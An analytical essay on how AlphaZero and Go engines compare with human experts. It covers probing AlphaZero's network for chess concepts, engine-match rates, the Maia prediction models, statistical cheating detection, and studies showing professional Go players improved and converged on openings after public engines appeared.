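The published games were also a selection. DeepMind released 210 of AlphaZero's chess games, including 20 highlights chosen by Sadler. About 84% of the games in the main match were drawn. Anyone who judged AlphaZero by the highlights would probably overestimate how often it sacrificed pieces.

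In his *Science* editorial *Chess, a Drosophila of reasoning* (2018), Kasparov was pleased that AlphaZero had a dynamic, open style like his own. He wrote that it put active pieces ahead of material and chose positions that looked risky to him, whereas people had expected machines to approach perfection through dry manoeuvring and endless draws. He argued that because AlphaZero programs itself, "its style reflects the truth".

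Part of what looks like AlphaZero's style was an accident of training. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021), co-written by former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, compared how four versions of the network, each trained from a different random starting point, replied to the Ruy Lopez opening. Two networks gave the Berlin Defence (3...Nf6) probabilities of 93% and 89%. The other two gave it less than 8% and strongly preferred 3...a6, although theory rates the two replies about equally. The same is true in Go, where 361points found that in one corner pattern Master usually made a solid connection, while AlphaGo Zero preferred a different reply.

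The word "alien" may fit AlphaZero's shogi better. Yoshiharu Habu, the only player to have held all seven major shogi titles, said that AlphaZero moved its king to the centre of the board, against shogi theory, and somehow kept control even though its position looked dangerous.

None of these experts had to predict anything. Sadler could list AlphaZero's habits after seeing thousands of games, which suggests he could have guessed the kind of move it would play next. Nobody reported asking him to predict the exact move, or testing whether he could tell a sound sacrifice from an unsound one in new positions.

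### Looking for human concepts in the network

McGrath and colleagues also looked for human ideas inside the network. The network processes a position in 20 layers, each outputting 16,384 numbers. They defined a concept as any rule that assigns a number to a position. A simple one gives 1 if a player has both bishops and 0 otherwise. They took more complicated ones from Stockfish's scoring rules, including king safety, threats, and mobility, which measures how freely the pieces can move.

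For each concept and each layer they fitted a probe, a formula that tries to recover the concept from the layer's output:

estimate = *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *b*

The *z*'s are the layer's numbers, and the fitting procedure chooses the weights *w* and the constant *b*. A penalty on the weights made each probe rely on relatively few of the numbers. The researchers fitted the probes on up to 100,000 positions from human games and tested them on 30,000 others. For concepts with a range of values, the score was

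*r*² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the average)

so a perfect probe scores 1 and one that always guesses the average scores 0.

Each probe had to be a simple formula, because a more powerful one might compute the concept directly from the positions of the pieces. As controls, the team fitted probes to the raw board and to an untrained network, and tried to recover random numbers in place of a concept. If a probe did well on a trained layer and badly on the controls, training had made the information easier to read.

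Many concepts passed, including Stockfish's overall evaluation, which probes on the middle layers could recover with an *r*² above 0.75 after 64,000 of the million training steps. Other probes could detect whether a player was able to capture the enemy queen or was facing checkmate on the next move. Probes did poorly on several pawn concepts, such as the number of pawns on squares of the same colour as a bishop.

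To find out when the concepts began to matter, the researchers used a handful of them to predict the network's estimate of who would win. Material began to matter at about 16,000 training steps. King safety, threats and mobility followed from about 32,000, and standard opening moves became established between 25,000 and 60,000. When the researchers used only piece counts, the pieces' relative values settled close to those in beginners' books after about 128,000 steps.

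Before Kramnik saw the other results, the team gave him 100 games from each pairing of successive versions to compare. He thought the version at 32,000 steps beat the one at 16,000 because it evaluated material soundly. He thought the version at 64,000 then evaluated king safety better, and the one at 128,000 could predict which attacks would succeed. His order fits the measurements, although many chess coaches would have guessed that material comes before king safety.

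He also remarked that the program seemed to learn tactics before positional play, and the team tested this with games from ten sharp openings and ten quiet ones. The version at 64,000 steps was stronger than the one at 32,000 by 365 Elo points in the sharp openings and 343 in the quiet ones, a difference too small to show whether he was right.

AlphaZero's range of first moves narrowed as it trained, whereas the range in human chess widened over time. Almost all recorded human games before 1800 began with 1.e4, and players gradually took up alternatives. By the end of the twentieth century, the spread of human first moves had grown from the equivalent of about 1.3 equally common moves to 3.7. AlphaZero's network began with all 20 first moves equally likely and narrowed them to the equivalent of about seven or eight.

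### What a successful probe does not prove

A high score shows that a concept can be read from the network, but the network may not use it. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that their method measures correlation, not causation, so the probe may have found something that merely accompanies the concept. For example, a probe for king safety could score well on a network that only tracks how many enemy pieces stand near the king, which is less than what a grandmaster means by the term. To show that the network uses a concept, researchers would have to change the relevant numbers and see whether its moves change as expected. McGrath and colleagues warn that such a change might produce a combination of numbers that never occurs in real positions, which would make the result hard to interpret.

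A low score also does not prove that AlphaZero lacks the information. The information may be in a form that a simple weighted sum cannot capture, or spread over more numbers than the penalty allows. If Stockfish's rule for threats combines facts with estimates of how much each threat is worth, a probe may fail only because AlphaZero's estimates differ.

Some apparent disagreements between the engines had a simple explanation. The team examined the positions where the probe's prediction of Stockfish's evaluation was furthest off. In all twelve where the probe favoured White more than Stockfish did, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's scoring rules can leave out such a capture because its search will account for it, while AlphaZero's network apparently accounts for the next move without search.

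The biggest limitation in judging whether AlphaZero was alien is that the researchers could test only for concepts they already had, using positions from human games. They also grouped the network's activity into patterns without a list of concepts. They could interpret some of these patterns, such as a count of the enemy pieces able to reach each square, but could not explain most of those in the later layers.

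### New ideas or new weights

Kasparov wrote that AlphaZero had re-evaluated even the relative values of the pieces, and Sadler thought that it placed less value on material. McGrath and colleagues found conventional piece values in AlphaZero, but these were averages over many positions, so both accounts can be right. A queen is worth about the usual amount on average, but in the game above Black's queen on h8 was worth very little. The researchers also found that Stockfish's more detailed material score became harder to recover from AlphaZero's later layers as training went on, as would be expected if the value AlphaZero gave a piece came to depend more on its surroundings.

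Most of what experts could describe in AlphaZero's style was therefore a new weighting of known ideas. AlphaZero rediscovered the twelve most popular human openings through self-play. Chess players already knew about attacking with the rook's pawn, sacrificing material for activity and shutting in enemy pieces, and Go players already knew the 3-3 invasion. AlphaZero and AlphaGo used these ideas earlier, more often, or in positions where people had thought the drawbacks too great. The new weighting still added knowledge, since any strong player knows that a pawn can be worth giving up but finds it hard to judge when.

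AlphaZero's play may also have contained ideas that the experts could not describe. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) found features in AlphaZero's games that are absent from human games, and its researchers then tried to teach some of them to grandmasters. Sadler and Kasparov could name only what they recognised, so they could hardly have reported such ideas in 2018.

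## How often experts choose the engine's move

Researchers have compared millions of human moves with the moves engines would have made in the same positions. Almost all of this work measures what players choose for themselves, not what they expect an engine to play.

### Chess players and Stockfish

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, measured how often players on Lichess, a free chess site, chose the engine's move. They sorted games into nine groups by the players' ratings, from 1100 to 1900, and took 10,000 games from each. They excluded the fastest games, moves made with less than 30 seconds on the clock, and each side's first five moves, which players often know by heart. This left about 500,000 positions in each group.

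The researchers then ran Stockfish on every position at fixed depths of 1 to 15 half-moves and counted how often it chose the move the person had played. At depth 15, the match rate was 41.1% for players rated 1900 and about five percentage points lower for players rated 1100. The rates were this close even though the stronger players should beat the weaker ones almost every time. Under the Elo formula, a player rated 800 points higher is expected to score 99%, although Lichess calculates its ratings slightly differently.

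The average Lichess rating is about 1525, so most of these players were far from expert. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg also tested players rated up to 2500 and found that strong engines matched strong players better. But even a perfect player would not always match Stockfish, because strong engines often choose different moves. Stockfish at depth 15 chose the same move as a late version of Leela Chess Zero, a free engine modelled on AlphaZero, in only 47% of positions. Stockfish at depth 11 chose the same move as Stockfish at depth 15 in 69%.

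These positions came from amateur games, and many were probably so lopsided that several moves would have won. Engines might agree more often in close grandmaster games. Still, a player who disagrees with Stockfish on half the moves may be playing very well. Leela agreed with Stockfish 47% of the time, not far above an amateur's 41%.

Kenneth Regan's model adjusts the expected match rate for the difficulty of the positions. In his slides *A Statistical Spectroscope for Fair Play and Growing Minds*, Regan starts from parameters typical of the player's rating, then adds up the model's probabilities that the player will choose the engine's first choice in each position. If a player has a 90% chance of finding the engine's move in one position, 50% in another and 20% in a third, the expected number of matches is 1.6 out of three. For three positions with an obvious recapture, each matched 95%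 of the time, the same player's expected number is 2.85.

Regan also measures how much value a player's inferior moves give away, scaled to the position. This measure penalizes a blunder much more than a move almost as good as the engine's, while a match rate counts both equally as misses. The model can also be run in reverse, finding the parameters that best fit the moves in a set of games and converting them into an Intrinsic Performance Rating. This rating depends on the quality of the moves, not on who won. Regan and Haworth used this approach to ask whether the best players of earlier decades were as strong as today's. Game results alone cannot answer that question if the players never met.

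### Shin Jin-seo's 37.5%

The Go player best known for resembling an engine is South Korea's Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked professional, who trains with the engine KataGo and is nicknamed "Shin-telligence". A 2022 study by the Korean Baduk League, a professional competition, found that Shin's moves matched an engine's 37.5% of the time, compared with an average of 28.5% for all players in the study (cited in Michelle Kim's MIT Technology Review article, reprinted by Griffin (2026) in *A decade after AlphaGo AI trained Go players are all thinking alike*).

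The article doesn't specify the engine, the search time or any rule for excluding moves, and the figure could mean very different things depending on whether the opening was counted. Many players told Kim that the first 50 moves are often identical to the engine's suggestions. In a game of 250 moves, Shin would make 125, including 25 in that opening. At a rate of 37.5%, about 47 of his moves would match the engine's. If all 25 opening moves matched, only about 22 of his other 100 did. If the study left the opening out, Shin matched the engine on 37.5% of the moves that are hardest to memorise, which is much more impressive.

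A Go engine also often has several moves of nearly equal value to choose from, especially early in the game, so the figures don't show that Shin is further from his engine than a Lichess amateur is from Stockfish. The article also cites a 2023 study in which over a third of top players' moves followed engine recommendations, but those could include the engine's second or third choices.

In an interview for Seoul Shinmun's *AI·인간의 미래, ‘공존’에 달렸다… 맞설 수 없다면 ‘동행’이 답이다* (2026), Shin said that top players have memorised most of the blue spots, the engine's top recommended moves, but that nobody can copy everything. He thought results depended on how well a player absorbed the engine's moves into his own game, rather than on who imitated it best.

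In July 2026, Shin played KataGo with a two-stone handicap. In the second game, KataGo began a long joseki, and Shin followed it for more than 50 moves without a mistake, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match*. With move 102 he cut a large white group in two, although KataGo calculated a lower win probability for fighting. The newspaper credits the cut with securing his advantage, and he won the game. The memorised sequence would raise his match rate with the engine, but the cut would probably count as a miss.

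### The missing prediction test

No published experiment seems to have asked strong players to predict a superhuman engine's next move separately from choosing their own. An obscure study may exist, but the well-known figures all come from players trying to play well. DeepMind later tested grandmasters on AlphaZero positions, but it also asked them to find good moves, so their scores also measure how they chose their own moves.

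In the closest experiment, from *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2025), participants watched a person, rather than an engine, play an unfamiliar game and predicted the player's moves. The researchers turned the predictions into a probability for each move and scored them by the average natural logarithm of the probability given to the move the player made. A turn scores −1.2 if 30% of participants predicted the player's move and −3.5 if 3% did.

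The watchers did about as well as the Intuitive Gamer, a computer model of how people reason about new games with quick, shallow simulation. However, they were asked where the player *should* move, which mixes predicting a move with choosing one. When watchers and players are equally new to a game, asking where the player *will* move may get much the same answer. The experiment could not show what happens when the player is far stronger than the watchers.

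Shin's match offers some anecdotal evidence about predicting KataGo's moves. He had learned in practice that if KataGo opened on a certain corner point and he answered in the matching way on the opposite side, similar games always followed. He told Kyunghyang Shinmun (*2분25초나 걸린 ‘신’의 첫수, 최강 카타고 허를 찔렀다···인간의 ‘자유의지’ AI의 완벽함 깨*) that he chose a different point in the third game to take a new path. He also expected KataGo not to gamble when behind, and he planned to exploit the fact that it always played the blue spot. These are useful predictions of the kind of move an engine will play, and Shin won the game easily. But he had arrived at them by playing KataGo repeatedly, so much of his knowledge came from the engine itself. In the first game, which he lost, KataGo played an early move he had never seen.

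### Programs that predict people

The reverse task, predicting human moves with a program, has received far more attention. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg built Maia, a chess network with much the same design as AlphaZero's, and trained it on human games instead of self-play. They made nine versions, each from 12 million games by players in one rating band. Maia uses the position and the last six moves by each side to predict the move that a person of the chosen rating is most likely to play, without searching ahead.

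The researchers tested it on the same positions as Stockfish and Leela. The table gives the player rating at which each program had its highest match rate.

| Program | Player rating | Match rate |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, depth 1 | 1900 | 39.1% |
| Stockfish, depth 5 | 1900 | 35.4% |
| Stockfish, depth 15 | 1900 | 41.1% |
| Leela, early version | 1100 | 26.3% |
| Leela, late version | 1900 | 46.0% |
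| Maia trained on 1100-rated players | 1200 | 50.8% |
| Maia trained on 1500-rated players | 1700 | 52.2% |
| Maia trained on 1900-rated players | 1900 | 52.9% |

Limiting Stockfish's search depth did not make it play like a weaker person. At every depth, it matched the moves of 1900-rated players more often than those of 1100-rated players. Of the Stockfish versions, depth 15 predicted moves best overall, even though it plays far better than the people in the test. Each version of Maia was most accurate for players rated near those whose games it was trained on. Its accuracy fell gradually for weaker and stronger players but stayed at or above 46% for players rated 1100 to 1900.

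Predicting a move can be quite different from choosing one. Stockfish, which picked the move it judged best, matched 41% of the moves of 1900-rated players, while Maia, which was trained only to predict the player's move, matched 53%. A grandmaster's match rate with an engine also comes from choosing moves rather than predicting them, so grandmasters might do noticeably better if they tried to predict the engine's move. Maia's 12-point gain is a poor guide to how much better, because Maia learned from millions of examples and was predicting people, who may have more regular habits than an engine.

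Adding even a small search to Maia lowered its accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points. The search presumably finds good replies that the person never considered. Giving Maia the preceding moves raised accuracy by about 3 points, perhaps because people tend to continue plans they have started.

All the programs predicted players' moves better when one move was much stronger than the rest, as with recaptures and other obvious moves. Maia's advantage over Leela was about the same in easy and hard positions, and it held even for blunders. The team also trained a separate network to predict when a player was about to make a bad mistake, defined as a move that lowers the player's winning chances by at least 10 percentage points. This network did clearly better than simpler methods. Yudkowsky had remarked that predicting an opponent's exact moves would include predicting the mistakes, which is now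 partly possible for ordinary players.

In the same study, the late version of Leela agreed with the strongest Maia in 63% of positions, but with Stockfish at depth 15 in only 47%. This is surprising because Leela was trained without human games, while Maia imitates club players. The network design that Leela and Maia share may explain part of this.

*Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess* (2020) trained Maia further on a single player's games and found that it then predicted that player's moves significantly better. *Maia-2* (2024) replaced Maia's nine networks with one for all ratings and tested whether its predictions changed sensibly from one skill level to the next. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) introduced Allie, which models how long people think and when they resign as well as which moves they choose.

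Two projects from 2025 report percentage gains over another method, which cannot be compared directly with Maia's 52.9%. *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess* (Skidanov, 2025) combines expert chess knowledge with machine learning to predict intermediate players' moves, mainly in the opening, and reports a 25% improvement. *Predicting Human Chess Moves* (2025) divides players into seven skill groups, learns which sequences of moves each group favours, and reports an improvement of up to 39.1% over its benchmark. If a benchmark predicted 30% of moves correctly, a relative gain of 39.1% would raise that to about 42%.

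No program can predict players' moves with 100% accuracy, because players of the same rating choose different moves in the same position. Even a program trained on millions of games often fails to predict an amateur's next move, so a player's strength is only one reason a move can be hard to predict.

### Moves that a partner cannot follow up

A player who copies an engine's move must find the next one alone. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (2024) tested a similar situation with two forms of chess in which a strong program shares a side with a weaker one. In partnered chess generally, the partners may alternate moves, or one may name a type of piece and the other decide where it goes. Either way, the partner's choices can ruin a strong player's plan.

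The researchers found that engines built to choose near-optimal moves made inadequate partners, because their choices don't depend on who will play the moves that follow. The researchers developed three ways to create programs that adjust for a weaker partner. The new programs outperformed an AlphaZero-type engine in the partnered games, although they were weaker at ordinary chess.

In a hypothetical position, a sharp sacrifice gives a side a 70% chance of winning if the partner finds the only good follow-up, and 20% otherwise. The partner will find it 30% of the time, so the sacrifice wins 35% of the time overall. A quieter move gives a 60% chance if the partner continues correctly and 50% if not. The partner will continue correctly 90% of the time, so the quieter move wins 59% of the time. An ordinary engine would still play the sacrifice, because it evaluates the position as if it would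 play every later move itself.

The same reasoning applies to a grandmaster who learns an engine's opening move without learning what comes next. It may also explain why match rates are an unreliable measure of good human play, since a person may do better with the second-best move. But the weaker partners in the experiments were programs. The results measure how much worse play gets when a partner fails to follow up a strong move, and a human partner might learn from seeing that move.

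### Telling an engine's moves from a person's

To recognise an engine's moves reliably, experts would need at least a rough idea of what engines do. Two anecdotes suggest that they may struggle to recognise them. Kasparov suspected that a human had intervened when Deep Blue played moves that came from its ordinary search, and the referee Toby Manning thought nobody could tell from AlphaGo's games against Fan Hui which side was the computer. Neither case was a controlled test, which would have mixed human and engine games of similar strength and hidden the players' names.

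Playing like an engine can also raise suspicions of cheating. The Chinese professional Li Xuanhao beat Shin in the Chunlan Cup, a major international tournament, with play that looked like an engine's. In the controversy that followed, another professional, Yang Dingxin, singled him out, according to Asia Business Daily's *Did the Chinese Player Who Defeated Shin Jinseo Use 'AI Tricks'?* Shin's own nickname praises him for playing like an engine. The resemblance is weak evidence against a professional, because honest professionals also spend much of their time learning KataGo's moves.

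A single move that matches the engine's choice is weak evidence of cheating. If an honest player of a certain strength would find the move half the time and a cheat would always play it, the match only doubles the odds that the player cheated. A match on a forced recapture does not change the odds. A move that only one honest player in 50 would find multiplies the odds by 50, but a strong player will produce a few such moves over a career, and an accuser who searches hundreds of games will find them.

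Statistical detection relies on many moves instead. Regan says in *Chess and Informatics* (2017) that he had kept away from computer chess for twenty years until the cheating accusations at the 2006 world championship match. His method compares a player's actual matches with the number his model expects, and expresses the difference as a *z*-score:

*z* = (actual matches − expected matches) / standard deviation

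A player with 200 counted moves over nine games and a 50% chance of matching the engine on each would be expected to match 100 times, with a standard deviation of about 7.1 if the moves are independent. If the player matches 120 times, the *z*-score is 2.8. Roughly one honest player in 350 would do at least as well by luck, so in a large open tournament such a score justifies only further investigation. Regan adjusts the calculation because successive decisions in a game are not independent.

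A cheat who uses an engine on only a few moves is much harder to catch this way, though those moves could still decide every game. If the same player consults the engine on two moves per game, that affects 18 moves, about nine of which he would have matched anyway. His expected total rises only to 109, a *z*-score of 1.3, which about one honest player in nine would reach.

The match rate also depends on which engine is used for comparison. In McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg's positions, someone who copied the late version of Leela on every move would have matched Stockfish at depth 15 only 47% of the time. Regan's measure of lost value should be better at exposing such a player, because Leela's moves would seldom be much worse than Stockfish's when the two differed.

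Some differences between people and engines appear only across many moves. Regan, Biswas and Zhou, in *Human and Computer Preferences at Chess*, found that the average error per move grows as either side's advantage increases, much more sharply for people than for computers. They also found that a person's expected score from a given evaluation is 2–3% lower when it is that person's turn to move. An engine's evaluation assumes a good next move, which the person may not find.

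Such differences show up over large sets of games, but it may be hard to judge even a player's approximate strength from a few moves. The program in *Predicting Human Chess Moves* assigned players to one of seven skill groups after the first 16 half-moves of a game. It was right at most 31.7% of the time, compared with about 14% for random guessing among equally common groups.

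## 2016 to 2026: professional Go players change and improve

For about a year after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, professionals could study its published games but could not test their own positions on it. In 2017 programmers released engines that used AlphaGo's methods and that anyone could run. Go archives record most major games move by move, so researchers could check whether professionals played better afterwards. Players may not use an engine during a professional match, so unless they cheat, any improvement must come from what they learned beforehand.

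### From study groups to the blue spot

Professionals used to learn from books, old games and one another. After a game, players would meet to replay it and argue over which move was the mistake. *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2021) cites a 2011 Korean newspaper headline that credited the country's strength at Go to "joint research".

Players can settle most of these arguments by checking an engine's win probabilities. An engine typically shows three to five candidate moves, the win probability after each, and the next five to ten moves it predicts. *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2023) quotes a 2021 interview in which Shin Jin-seo said that engines had made replaying and discussing games "almost meaningless". He counts a move as an error if it lowers his win probability from 60% to 40%, and as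 a critical mistake if the drop is from 80% to 20%. This is one player's account, and some groups may well still meet to discuss games. In 2019, Shin had said that he used an engine to predict his opponents' early moves, which makes sense if they study the same engine.

By 2026 professionals mostly trained alone. Fanatical Futurist's *AI and intelligence* (2026) describes Shin Jin-seo opening KataGo every morning and following the blue spot that marks its recommended move, and calls it practically impossible to compete professionally without an engine. It also says that more women are climbing the ranks because engines have widened access to training. This is plausible, since players outside the best study groups can now get the same analysis as anyone else, but the claim is hard to judge without figures. According to Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think*, professionals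 copy the engine's moves instead of developing their own style. Lee Sedol, who had learned Go as an art and retired three years after losing to AlphaGo, said that "if you copy your moves from an answer key, that's no longer art" in an interview quoted in towforce's forum post *Article* (2026).

### Measuring the quality of a move

In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Shin, Kim and colleagues measured how good professional moves were from 1950 to 2021. They took up to 60 opening moves from each game, more than 5.8 million in all, and had KataGo choose its own move in every position. KataGo simulated 10,000 game patterns for each human decision, or 58 billion altogether. The researchers then compared its win probability after its own move with its win probability after the professional's:

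quality = 100 − (win probability after KataGo's move − win probability after the player's move)

Suppose White is to play move 24. KataGo's choice would give White a 54% chance of winning, and the professional plays a move that gives 51.5%. The professional's move scores 97.5, which is 100 minus the difference of 2.5 percentage points.

The score depends on how close the game is. If White already had a 97% chance of winning, a move that wasted several points of territory might lower that chance by only half a percentage point and score 99.5. This matters less in the first 60 moves, because few professional games are decided so early.

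The researchers took each player's median score for each year and estimated how scores that year differed from those in 1950. They adjusted for lasting differences between players so that a change in who was playing wouldn't look like a change in how well people played. The quality of play hardly rose between 1950 and 2016, which surprised the researchers. It then climbed steeply after AlphaGo's victory and the release of public engines.

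They noticed one possible exception in the first ten moves, where quality seems to have risen slightly and then fallen back in the 1980s. They suggest that players may have discovered better openings but dropped them because they did not recognize their value.

### New moves and familiar ones

The same researchers also measured how early each game departed from all previous games in the archive. If the first nine moves had occurred before in the same order but the tenth made the sequence new, move 10 was the game's novel move. The formula is

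novelty = 60 − number of the first novel move

so this game scores 50, and one that became new at move 7 scores 53. More than half of the novel moves came before move 10. Novelty scores should fall over time, because a growing archive contains more sequences to repeat, and they mostly did until AlphaGo. After 2016 and 2017 they rose sharply.

Shin and colleagues then estimated how the quality of novel moves had changed compared with all other moves, controlling for the player and the move number. The table shows average quality in percentage points, relative to familiar moves before superhuman engines.

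| | Before superhuman engines | After |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar moves | 0 | +0.60 |
| Novel moves | −0.61 | +0.50 |

Before AlphaGo, professionals' novel moves were usually slightly worse than familiar ones. Afterwards the gap almost disappeared, because novel moves improved by 1.11 points and familiar ones by 0.60.

Novel moves account for only roughly 3% of the average gain, because each game has just one by this definition, or about one in 60 of the moves studied. This probably understates the role of new ideas, since every later move in the game counts as familiar even though the position is new. Shin and colleagues leave open whether professionals improved by trying new moves or found good new moves because they knew more.

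### Fewer and smaller errors

Choi and colleagues studied the years around the change more closely in a 2025 paper in the *Strategic Management Journal*. They analyzed 749,190 moves by 1,241 players, taking the first 30 moves of each of 24,973 professional games played from 2015 to 2019. They compared games from before and after February 2017, when Gian-Carlo Pascutto updated his public engine Leela with a method like AlphaGo's. They used a later engine, Leela Zero, to estimate how much each move reduced the player's win probability, then averaged the loss over each player's 15 moves in a game.

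Before February 2017, the average move lowered a player's chance of winning by 2.47 percentage points compared with Leela Zero's choice. Afterwards, the average loss was 0.756 points smaller, a drop of about 30%. A player's total loss over 15 moves fell from about 37 points to 26, though the opponent's mistakes offset much of it in both periods.

The researchers counted a move as an error if it lowered the player's win probability by at least 10 points. Errors became 33.7% less frequent. Their estimates imply that a professional went from making one error in the opening every six games to one every nine. The largest drop in win probability from a single move in the opening also shrank by 21.9%, from about 6.5 points to 5.1.

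Players under about 27, the median age, improved by 0.20 to 0.27 points more per move than older players, depending on the statistical model. The difference was largest in the opening, averaging 0.203 points per move over the first 30 moves but only 0.050 over the first 180. These averages imply that about two-thirds of the younger players' extra gain came from their own first 15 moves. Choi and colleagues attribute this to the uncertainty of a nearly empty board, where players had relied most on convention. Opening positions also recur often, so players can study them at home and expect to use what they learn.

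Players at all levels improved. The gap between the weakest players' moves and the engine's shrank by up to 49.3%, slightly more than the 44.8% for the top tenth. Professionals in China and South Korea improved significantly more than those in Japan, where people had shown far less interest in AlphaGo.

### Watching the moves or examining the analysis

In 2021, Shin and colleagues tested whether players had improved by watching a superhuman engine's moves or only after they could see its analysis. They split about 1.36 million moves from games between Korean professionals, again evaluated with Leela Zero, at two dates. On 15 March 2016 AlphaGo completed its match against Lee, and players could begin to learn from its published moves. On 25 October 2017 Leela Zero appeared, and players could look up its candidate moves, win probabilities and expected continuations in any position.

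Move quality barely changed between the two dates but improved markedly after the second. The gains came in each player's first 50 moves, roughly the first 100 of the game. Players did not clearly improve in moves 51 to 140, although they had plenty of room to improve in the middle of the game.

The study also compared South Korean players in military service with other professionals. South Korean men must serve for 18 to 24 months before they turn 29. Players in the service had little access to engines and could enter at most about one tournament a month. Their moves did not improve after Leela Zero's release, except in one month, while other professionals' moves did.

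This suggests that professionals gained little from AlphaGo's moves alone, but the comparison with soldiers doesn't isolate the effect of having an engine. Soldiers also had less time to practise, played fewer games and saw less of their colleagues. With so few games, a modest improvement could easily have gone undetected.

The researchers conclude that players need to see an engine's "reasoning processes". But the same evidence fits a narrower explanation, that players may have needed to test their own ideas more than they needed to see how the engine chose its moves. Leela Zero let them pick any position, try a move and see at once how much it lost, which they could not do with AlphaGo's published games. Leela Zero also showed only moves and numbers, without the reasons a teacher might give, such as "this group is weak". The timing complicates the comparison too, because professionals had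 had only 19 months to absorb AlphaGo's ideas when Leela Zero arrived.

The earlier dividing line that Choi and colleagues use fits this account reasonably well. In their model, players improved by only about 0.22 points per move in the first full quarter after Leela's update, and the improvement grew by about 0.12 points each quarter after that. Players therefore seem to have learned steadily from 2017 on.

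### An engine judging its own pupils

All of these measurements use an engine to score players who had studied similar engines. In the KataGo study, a professional who copies KataGo's first choice scores 100 even if another move is better. Different training runs of AlphaZero preferred different replies to the same chess opening. If a Go engine has a similar preference, players who adopt it will appear to have improved.

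The engines are much stronger than any professional, so most moves they rate highly are probably good. The rise also appears whether KataGo or Leela Zero rates the moves. But both programs learned through self-play, and they may favor some of the same kinds of moves.

Game results between people provide a check that doesn't depend on an engine. In the games Choi and colleagues studied, players whose opening moves were better by one percentage point on average won about 2.6 percentage points more often. Younger players, who had improved most, won 53.1% of their games against older players in 2015 and 2016, and 58.5% from 2017 to 2019. But the younger players were also gaining experience during those years, and some older players were presumably past their best. After adjusting for rank and other differences, the researchers found an increase of 2.4 percentage points and attributed 18.9% of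 it to better opening moves.

Results of games between professionals cannot show how much the whole profession improved, because every win for one professional is a loss for another. Handicap games against a fixed engine could show this if professionals had played enough of them before and after 2017. Shin Jin-seo beat KataGo 2–1 with two handicap stones in 2026, a match Lantz discusses in *go lives*, but there is no comparable match from the years before engines.

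A professional also gets a lower quality score for choosing a slightly lower-rated move that he knows how to follow up, even if that move improves his actual chances of winning.

### Memory or understanding

If professionals had merely memorised openings, their scores would rise without their judging positions any better. Shin and colleagues tested this in several ways in their 2023 paper. They first removed every move that matched KataGo's choice, about 40% of the total. The remaining moves still improved after 2016. (The 40% covers only the first 60 moves, so it cannot be compared directly with Shin Jin-seo's 37.5% match rate.)

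They then looked at moves 21 to 50. By move 21, 99% of games had reached a sequence nobody had played before, so a player could hardly have memorised the reply to the whole position. Move quality still improved. It also improved on the move right after an opponent departed from KataGo's choice, when a memorised line should have stopped being useful.

Exact copying of whole games therefore cannot explain the improvement. But Go players mostly memorise corner sequences, and these checks do much less to rule out that explanation. A position can be new as a whole and still contain a corner that the player has studied move by move. Someone who learns a joseki from an engine will also look up the usual mistakes and how to punish them, so a good answer to an opponent's mistake may also come from memory. A player who half remembers a line may play the move an engine ranks second or third, and that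 move stays in the data when the researchers remove exact matches.

Novelty also still rose when they counted only novel moves that differed from KataGo's choice. In another check, they generated 600,000 moves of engine self-play and added them to the archive, dated just before AlphaGo's victory. If professionals had been copying novelties from engines, many of their moves should no longer have counted as new, yet the trend hardly changed. However, 600,000 moves make only 10,000 openings of 60 moves each. Professionals had explored far more than that with their own engines, so the archive would still have lacked many lines they could have copied.

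The 2021 finding that each player's moves after the fiftieth did not clearly improve may be the result that best separates memory from judgement. A general gain in judgement should have improved those moves too. Players seem to have learned a great deal about openings and the fights that follow directly from them, but much less that carries over to the rest of the game. However, they may understand the middle game better than before but face harder positions in it.

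### No group without engines

Choi and colleagues acknowledge that they have no clean control group, because older and Japanese players could use engines too. They argue that this makes their estimates too low. If older players also learned from engines, the difference between young and old measures only how much more the young learned. For the same reason, the gap of 0.203 points between the age groups is much smaller than the overall improvement of 0.756 points.

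This holds only if the two groups would otherwise have kept pace. The researchers found no difference between the groups' trends in the two years before Leela's update, which somewhat supports that assumption. Their comparison between countries is weaker. They estimated exposure partly from Google searches for AlphaGo, where Japan scored 4, South Korea 92 and China 100. People who searched for AlphaGo were not necessarily professionals who train with an engine, and the three countries also differ in how they teach young players.

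Choi and colleagues also checked whether players had improved simply because a program gave them more practice. They found no improvement after the 2015 release of Crazy Stone, another Go program. But Crazy Stone was far weaker than professionals, with an Elo rating just below 2,000 against about 3,800 for the best humans. Few professionals would have wanted to train against it, so this result doesn't show whether they gained from the quality of Leela's advice or from having an opponent near their own level that was always available.

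Even so, it is hard to think of another cause that fits all the evidence. Quality had been nearly flat for 66 years and rose when public engines appeared. At the same time, professionals began to play the engines' top-ranked moves more often. The share of moves matching Leela Zero's first choice rose by 3.1 percentage points more among younger players than among older ones, while the share among its top five rose by only 1.8 points more. A larger difference for first choices is what one would expect if younger players had been studying the moves Leela Zero ranked highest.

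### Have openings become more alike?

In *The dual edges of AI*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) looked for changes in corner play in professional games from 2003 to 2021. They defined a standard pattern as the first eight alternating moves in one quarter of the board. They used only the first quarter in which the players fought, because stones already on the board affect which pattern is best in later corners.

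The five most popular patterns from before 2017 quickly went out of use. The pattern that became most popular afterwards had almost never occurred before, but it soon made up 18.7% of all patterns. The four most common patterns each year used to make up 8% to 13% of the total, and their share rose to as much as 37%.

The researchers also measured variety by adding up the squares of all the patterns' shares. If every pattern is equally common, dividing 1 by this sum gives the number of patterns. The sum rose from about 0.005 to 0.05, so variety fell from the equivalent of about 200 equally common patterns to 20.

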